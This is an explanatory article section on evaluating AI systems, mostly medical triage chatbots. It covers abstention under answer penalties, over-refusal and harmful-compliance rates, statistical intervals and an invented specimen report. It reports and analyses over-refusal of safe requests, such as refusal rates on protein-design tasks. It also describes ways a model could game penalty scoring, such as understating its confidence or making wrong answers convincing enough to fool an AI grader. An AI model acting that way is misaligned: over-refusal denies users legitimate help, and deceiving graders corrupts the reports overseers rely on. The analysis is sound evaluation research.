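*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 models on 1,273 medical questions with stated penalties for wrong answers. No model ever abstained, although their error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. The paper reports that every model scored below zero at penalties of 5 or more. That doesn't fit the 6% figure, because a model that answers everything and gets 6% wrong stays above zero until the penalty reaches about 16. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o abstained 4.91% of the time without a penalty and 20.76% of the time when a wrong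 answer lost 100 points. At that penalty, it should have answered only when it was more than 99% sure.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (January 2026) tested models under rising penalties for wrong answers. The models' stated confidence barely changed, which is correct because the penalty doesn't affect how likely an answer is to be right. But they kept answering even when the penalty for a wrong answer was far larger than the reward for a right one. This resembles the behavior of the models in the previous section that estimated risk well but ignored the cost ratio.

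Models also have a default threshold for abstaining. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates that Gemma 27B answers when its confidence is above about 38.6%. That would be the best policy if a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 0.63 points and abstaining scored 0. When the researchers gave the model a threshold, it followed the instruction only partly and was somewhat too cautious.

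*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), an October test of short factual questions, multiplies every score by 1 − t, where t is the target. At a target of 85%, a right answer earns 0.15 points and a wrong one loses 0.85. This keeps a very strict target from dominating an average over several targets, and it doesn't change when a model should answer.

### Refusing safe requests and helping with unsafe ones

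A chatbot can also refuse because a request might be harmful. Refusing a safe request is called over-refusal and corresponds to an unnecessary referral. Helping with an unsafe request is called harmful compliance and corresponds to a missed emergency.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured how often 21 models that anyone can download refuse safe requests and how often they help with harmful ones. The two rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03), so knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Here are the results for five of the models on OR-Bench, a benchmark that includes many safe requests that look harmful.

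| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Al Hasan and Biswas identify the models that no other model beats on both error rates, without weighting the errors. This rules out Llama and Airavata, because Qwen does better on both rates. Choosing among Qwen, DeepSeek and Falcon requires knowing how bad harmful compliance is relative to over-refusal, and what share of requests are harmful. When 1% are harmful, DeepSeek does less harm than Qwen only if harmful compliance is less than 1.8 times as bad as over-refusal, and Falcon does less harm than Qwen only if harmful compliance is more than about 5,400 times as bad.

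Harmful compliance is also harder to measure than over-refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas used two AI judges, which largely agreed about over-refusal but differed substantially about harmful compliance. The comparison between Qwen and Falcon depends on a gap of 0.16 percentage points in harmful compliance, so a different judge could easily change the result.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 47 protein design tasks. Each task has three versions that differ mainly in the target protein: benign, borderline, and "dual-use", meaning the research could also help someone cause harm. The models' refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

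Grok 4.20 had the highest Youden's J (sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate), at 0.787, although six other models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower on J than earlier versions and was no better at detecting dual-use requests.

Youden's J gives equal weight to the rates of harmful compliance and over-refusal, but not to individual errors. It ranks models in the same order as expected cost does when one harmful compliance is (1 − prevalence) ÷ prevalence times as bad as one over-refusal, where prevalence is the share of real requests that are harmful. If 1% of requests are harmful, using J means treating harmful compliance as 99 times as bad as over-refusal. If 10% are harmful, the ratio is 9.

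The reference standard is also debatable. Weidener and colleagues assigned the versions using official lists of dangerous organisms and toxins, but a scientist may study a toxin to find a treatment, so refusing a dual-use request isn't always right. They included 15 other prompts that a model clearly should refuse, and three models failed to refuse even those. Nine of 18 models often gave hedged or partial help with dual-use requests, which a score based only on refusing or complying can't represent.

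### Can systems game the penalties?

Under the rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, a system that knows its chance of being right gets the highest expected score by answering when that chance is above the target and abstaining when it is below. The rule is meant to encourage this behaviour, which weakens the objection that explicit penalties train a system to maximise its score instead of recognising what it doesn't know. The objection is stronger when the score leaves out something that matters.

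During training, CRS-Triage could have reduced its penalties by assigning low confidence to every patient, because deferring carried no penalty. Qiang and colleagues prevented this by adding a penalty when average confidence fell below a set level. The confidence-target rule discourages unnecessary abstention, because a model that is 95% sure of its answer gives up an expected 0.8 points if it abstains at the 75% target.

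A system that always abstains can still outscore a useful one. At the 90% target it scores 0, while a system that answers everything and is right 80% of the time averages −1. That ranking is correct if the penalty reflects the real harm, but not necessarily if someone picked the target arbitrarily. Testing at several targets, including 0%, would show how the two systems differ, since at 0% the system that answers everything would average 0.8 and the one that abstains would still score 0.

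Training with a single penalty also teaches a model a single confidence threshold for answering. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) instead trains one model to follow whatever confidence target it is given, and reports that this largely preserves the model's other abilities. Even then, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out, the incentive doesn't ensure that a model accurately estimates its chance of being right.

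The most serious way to game the rule is to fool the grader. Kalai and colleagues note that AI graders sometimes mark wrong answers as correct. If a grader did this for 30% of wrong answers at the 75% target, answering would score better on average than abstaining whenever a model was more than 64% sure, and training would also reward the model for making wrong answers more convincing. Raising the penalty would not stop a model from learning to deceive the grader, so developers need to check a sample of the answers the grader accepted.

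## How reliable a measured error rate is, and how to report it

Every score so far depends on error rates measured on a limited number of cases. At Placentia the paramedics gave red tags to both patients who needed one, a sensitivity of 100%. Kahn and colleagues had set a target of 90% before they looked at the records, but two patients are too few to show whether START meets it. The paper's 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 15.8% to 100%. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests. The lower limit is easy to check, because a triage method that catches 15.8% of critical patients would catch two out of two in 0.158 × 0.158 = 2.5% of tests.

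### Rare errors need many emergencies

Suppose a health service will accept a chatbot only if it misses fewer than 5% of emergencies. A chatbot that misses exactly 5% has a probability of 0.95ⁿ of catching all n emergencies in a test. That probability first falls below 5% at n = 59, so a test with no misses must include at least 59 emergencies to show, with 95% confidence, that the true miss rate is below 5%. To show that the rate is below 1%, it must include at least 299.

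Even a good system may fail a test that allows no misses. A larger test can allow a few misses and still support the same conclusion.

| Emergencies in the test | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 30% |
| 93 | 1 | 44% |
| 124 | 2 | 55% |
| 181 | 4 | 70% |

A chatbot that comfortably meets the standard would therefore fail the smallest test more than two times out of three. If 5% of ordinary patients are emergencies, finding 181 emergencies takes about 3,600 cases.

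The usual formula for a 95% interval is also unreliable here. It adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ n), which is zero when a system makes no errors, so the interval has no width and wrongly implies certainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked the formula on simulated tests where they knew the true rate. Its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often on smaller tests. They recommend the Wilson interval, which standard software can calculate, or a Bayesian one. For two out of two, the Wilson interval starts at 34%, while the exact method that Kahn and colleagues used starts at 15.8% because it is deliberately cautious.

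A confidence interval can also change the conclusion about whether a system meets a limit. Verily's assistant under-triaged 28 of 406 urgent cases, or 6.9%, which is above its limit of 5%. But the Wilson interval runs from 4.8% to 9.8%, so the true rate could be just under the limit. A test against a limit can show that a system meets it, show that it doesn't, or be inconclusive.

### Sixteen versions of one patient

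These calculations assume that the cases are independent. The 64 emergency answers in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* were not independent, because they came from 16 variants of each of four vignettes. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 13 and 15 of the 16 variants for the two asthma vignettes, but 5 and 0 of the 16 for the two ketoacidosis vignettes.

Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an average:

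design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of answers per vignette, and ρ (rho) measures how alike those answers are. ρ is 0 when answers to the same vignette are no more alike than answers to different vignettes, and 1 when answers to the same vignette are always identical. The margin of error grows by a factor equal to the square root of the design effect.

With 33 misses in 64 answers, the margin would be about ±12 percentage points if the answers were independent. If we instead assume that ρ is 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.8 = 13 and the margin is 12.2 × √13, or about ±44 points.

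The published counts also allow an estimate of ρ. The standard method compares the variation between vignettes (a mean square of 3.06) with the variation within them (0.114), which gives ρ = (3.06 − 0.114) ÷ (3.06 + 15 × 0.114) = 0.62. But the four vignettes describe only two patients, each with and without measurements. Treating each patient as one cluster of 32 answers gives a ρ of 0.67.

| How the 64 answers are treated | ρ | Margin around 52% | Equivalent number of independent answers |
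|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0 | ±12 points | 64 |
| Four vignettes, ρ estimated | 0.62 | ±39 points | 6 |
| Four vignettes, ρ assumed | 0.80 | ±44 points | 5 |
| Two patients, ρ estimated | 0.67 | ±57 points | 3 |

The last margin covers every possible rate from 0% to 100%. Even these margins are probably too narrow, because an estimate of ρ from two or four clusters is very rough. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for this kind of correction, and Bowyer and colleagues found that the correction is inadequate on small tests.

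The same problem affects the reassuring result on textbook emergencies, where ChatGPT Health made no errors in 128 answers. The true miss rate would almost certainly be below 2.3% if those answers were independent, but it could be as high as 53% if they count as four patients.

How much clustering matters depends on the question. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) distinguish between how a model would do on the same problems again and how it would do on new ones. Only the variation within each vignette matters for the first question, so the ChatGPT Health margin shrinks to about ±8 points. That is precise enough for a developer checking whether an update has fixed the advice for these patients. A hospital needs the wider margin because it wants to know about patients the test didn't include.

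Zhou and colleagues measured both on 99 programming problems. Each of 16 models attempted every problem five times with each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. The median ρ was 0.74. Treating every attempt as independent made the intervals about half as wide as they should have been for new problems and twice as wide as necessary for the same problems. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking were too close to tell apart.

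Adding more variants of each vignette doesn't solve this, because with a ρ of 0.62, four vignettes can never provide more information than 4 ÷ 0.62, or about 6.5, independent answers. To measure a rate near 50% to within 10 points, a team could use 96 separate vignettes once each. With 16 variants of each vignette, it would need 62 vignettes and 992 answers. Variants are useful for testing whether a detail such as gender changes the advice, but writing vignettes about more patients is a better way to make the measured rate more precise.

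Miller (2024) found in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that allowing for clusters tripled the margin of error on a reading test with several questions about each passage. He recommends publishing the number of clusters beside the number of questions. *evalci* (2026) describes software that calculates the confidence intervals from a table of individual results, so researchers no longer need to write their own code.

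Miller also recommends comparing two systems case by case when they have taken the same test. Suppose one system misses 40 of 400 emergencies and another misses 20, a difference of five points. The totals alone give a margin of error of ±3.6 points. If all 20 of the second system's misses are among the first system's 40, a case-by-case comparison reduces the margin to ±2.1 points, because the same cases were difficult for both systems.

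### Repeated runs and reworded messages

A precise error rate can still predict future errors poorly, because a system may answer the same patient differently on another day. Four tests check for different causes of this inconsistency.

| Question | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Does the system repeat its answer? | Send identical messages several times |
| Does it ignore irrelevant changes? | Reword the message, or change a detail that shouldn't matter |
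| Does an update change its advice? | Run the same cases on each version |
| Does it work for other people and places? | Test it at several sites and publish results for each patient group |

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured how consistently AI agents succeed or fail when they repeat a task. Agents are systems that carry out tasks using tools such as web browsers and databases. The team ran 15 models five times on each task and scored each task's consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. Consistency was low across all the models, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. The team turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' answers where it could, so people using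 ordinary settings may see more variation.

This score measures only consistency, so a system that is wrong every time can still score well. ChatGPT Health gave the same bad advice in 15 of 16 variants of the asthma vignette without measurements, which would score 0.77. It gave the right advice 11 times out of 16 for the ketoacidosis vignette with blood tests, which would score 0.14.

Two systems with the same error rate can therefore need different remedies. Suppose one always misses the same 10% of emergencies, and another has a 10% chance of missing any emergency each time it is asked. Asking the first system again would not help, but asking the second three times and following the most urgent answer would reduce its misses to 0.1%, provided its errors are independent. If the second system also has a 10% chance of referring a patient who could wait, this procedure would raise that chance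 to 27%.

Rabanser and colleagues tested the effect of irrelevant changes by rewording each task five times and dividing accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals. Models differed widely on this measure, although most handled technical faults well, such as a tool that stopped responding. The ratio can miss many changes, because a system still scores 1 if rewording turns ten correct answers wrong and ten wrong answers correct. For triage, it is more useful to count how many patients received less urgent advice after rewording and how many received more urgent advice.

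Fraile Navarro and colleagues sent two models 16 variants each of the asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes, without measurements. GPT-5.2 recommended the emergency department every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so for 7 of the 16 asthma variants and 9 of the 16 ketoacidosis variants, and its recommendations varied most when a friend or relative had played down the symptoms. Some of this variation might have appeared even if the researchers had sent Claude the same message 16 times. A test of irrelevant changes therefore needs to run each variant several times to distinguish the effect of the change from ordinary variation.

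Someone also has to decide which changes are irrelevant. Race and gender shouldn't affect whether a patient with ketoacidosis goes to hospital. A patient's lack of transport shouldn't change how urgent the case is, but it is a good reason to change the practical advice.

Real patients vary their messages far more than researchers do. Ranji's *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage* describes a randomised experiment by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used language models to decide what to do about common medical scenarios. The models gave accurate advice when given the scenarios directly, but were far less accurate when people described the symptoms themselves. People left out information or misread the answers, and the models sometimes responded inconsistently to similar symptoms.

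### New versions, other sites and other patients

Developers can update a chatbot without telling its users, so an error rate needs a date and, where possible, a version number. The best way to compare versions is to run the same fixed set of cases on each and count how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right, because two versions that each miss ten emergencies may miss different ones.

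Fraile Navarro and colleagues' results show that systems with similar overall scores can make different errors. On one variant of each of the 60 original vignettes, ChatGPT Health's published answers were acceptable 80.0% of the time, compared with 81.8% for six newer models. On this variant, ChatGPT Health missed the asthma emergency described with measurements and caught the one described without them. The newer models always caught the one with measurements, and all eight of their misses were on the one without. Because these are different products, the comparison doesn't directly test an update, but a developer who compared only the overall scores would not have noticed the difference.

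Over a longer period, Rabanser and colleagues compared models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Reliability improved moderately on customer service tasks and hardly at all on a broader set of tasks that included web research. Calibration and compliance with rules, such as checking a customer's identity, improved noticeably. The customer service results cover only 26 tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. With 26 tasks, an accuracy of 50% would have a margin of error of about ±19 points, however many times the team ran each task.

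Testing at several sites shows whether a result depends on one hospital's patients or habits. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a mammogram-reading AI system on 115,973 cases from five screening services. The system found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader, and would have recalled 6.5% of women for more tests instead of 5.5%. That is between five and six extra recalls for each extra cancer found. Performance held up at all five services despite differences in their patients and procedures.

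Error rates for patient groups are reliable only when each group includes enough patients. Ramaswamy and colleagues published ChatGPT Health's errors by medical specialty, and over-triage in clear cases ranged from 0% in endocrinology to 97% in gastroenterology. Each of those figures comes from 32 answers about one invented patient, so they can't be used to compare specialties.

A system with a low error rate can still fail if it must meet a pass mark in every group. Suppose a system misses 1% of emergencies in each of ten groups, and a regulator requires it to catch 59 out of 59 emergencies in every group. It would pass all ten tests less than 1% of the time. Publishing an interval for each group's miss rate is more informative than publishing pass or fail results.

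### A margin set before the trial

A Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening shows how to report both kinds of error with a limit chosen in advance. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to one of two procedures in 2021 and 2022. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read it and helped them look for cancers.

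The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that didn't detect them and before the next one is due. They are the nearest equivalent of missed emergencies, although some will have grown since the scan. The researchers would accept an AI procedure that reduced radiologists' workload if its rate was at most 20% higher than the standard procedure's, or about 3.5 extra interval cancers per 10,000 women.

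| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4–84.2%) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3%) |
| Specificity | 98.5% (98.4–98.6%) | 98.5% (98.4–98.6%) |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end of that interval is just below the limit of 1.20, so the AI procedure met the limit. The interval also includes 1, so the trial does not show that AI reduced interval cancers. If the researchers had chosen the limit after seeing the results, they could have picked one that the AI was certain to meet.

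The specificity figures show that the higher sensitivity did not come from recalling more healthy women, which is the easiest way to raise it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives recall rates from an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women. With AI, radiologists recalled 2.2% of women, compared with 2.0% without it, and the false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups.

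Most of the rise in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening. The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without it, while about 82 and 93 interval cancers appeared afterwards. Some of the extra cancers found at screening might have become dangerous later, and others might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up would help to distinguish them.

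A triage service could run a trial in the same way, but it would need many patients. Suppose current practice misses 5% of emergencies, the new system is equally good, and the service will accept at most two more misses per 100 emergencies. To have an 80% chance of showing that the new system meets this limit, the trial would need about 1,900 emergencies in each group.

### What a report should contain

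Two guidelines already cover much of what researchers should publish. One is STARD-AI, a version of an older checklist for studies of diagnostic tests. Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues (2025) present it as a minimum set of criteria in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. According to *AUDIT-AI*, a study plan that follows STARD-AI, it has 40 items, of which 14 are new and specific to AI and four are revised. Researchers using the older checklist were already expected to report a table of results against the reference standard, and confidence intervals.

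The other is TRIPOD-LLM, for studies that develop or test language models in health care. Its developers intend to keep updating it. According to a summary of *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, it emphasises transparency, human oversight and performance on specific tasks. It also covers prompts, and Ramaswamy and colleagues cited it when they told their peer reviewers that they had tried only one prompt wording. Following a guideline lets readers see a study's weaknesses but doesn't fix them.

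The guidelines allow one-sided reporting. A single overall score satisfies the first item in *The STARD-AI checklist*, which requires at least one measure of accuracy in the title or abstract. Researchers should give both error rates there, with their denominators. Neither guideline specifies how much worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary referral, so researchers also need to state the range of cost ratios for which their conclusion holds.

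They should also state how common emergencies were in the test, because this can change people's behavior as well as the results. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. They caught 81% of the cancers with a specificity of 67%. In ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, radiologists reading the same scans had caught 61% with a specificity of 98%. Recalculating costs for a different prevalence can't correct for this, because the readers in the test were quicker to suspect cancer.

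Here is a specimen report on an invented chatbot. The intervals are 95% Wilson intervals.

| | Emergency | Not an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot says go now | 188 | 60 |
| Chatbot says wait | 10 | 332 |
| No clear answer (counted as wait) | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 200 | 400 |

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Telling adults who message a city health service whether to go to an emergency department now |
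| System | Version 3.1, tested 2–6 November 2026; full instructions in the appendix |
| Cases | 600 vignettes about 600 different patients; 33% emergencies, compared with an expected 5% in use |
| Reference standard | Majority vote of three doctors who sorted the cases separately using written criteria; they disagreed on 66 cases (kappa 0.83) |
| Missed emergencies | 12 of 200, or 6.0% (3.5–10.2%); limit set in advance: 5% |
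| Unnecessary referrals | 60 of 400, or 15.0% (11.8–18.8%); limit set in advance: 20% |
| Trade-off curve | Sensitivity 97%, 94% and 87% with false-alarm rates of 24%, 15% and 8%; the middle setting is the one in use |
| Cost range at 5% prevalence | Better than referring nobody above a cost ratio of 3, and better than referring everybody below 269 |
| Without the disputed cases | 8 of 180 emergencies missed (4.4%) |
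| Four more identical runs | 9 of the 188 emergencies caught were missed at least once |
| Reworded messages | Advice became less urgent for 5 emergencies and more urgent for 2 |
| Change from version 3.0 | 6 emergencies newly caught and 4 newly missed |
| Missed emergencies by age | 65 and over: 7 of 70, or 10.0% (4.9–19.2%); under 65: 5 of 130, or 3.8% (1.7–8.7%) |

The chatbot meets its limit for unnecessary referrals, since the whole interval is below 20%. The results don't settle whether it meets the limit for missed emergencies. It would have had to miss no more than four of the 200 emergencies to show a rate below 5%.

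The range of cost ratios is also uncertain. Its upper end of 269 is based on only 12 missed emergencies, and would be about 160 if the true miss rate were 10.2%. This would not affect a health service with a cost ratio of 10.

The difference between age groups could be due to chance, but a 10% miss rate among older patients would be serious if real. The developers should test the chatbot on more emergencies in people over 65 before releasing it.
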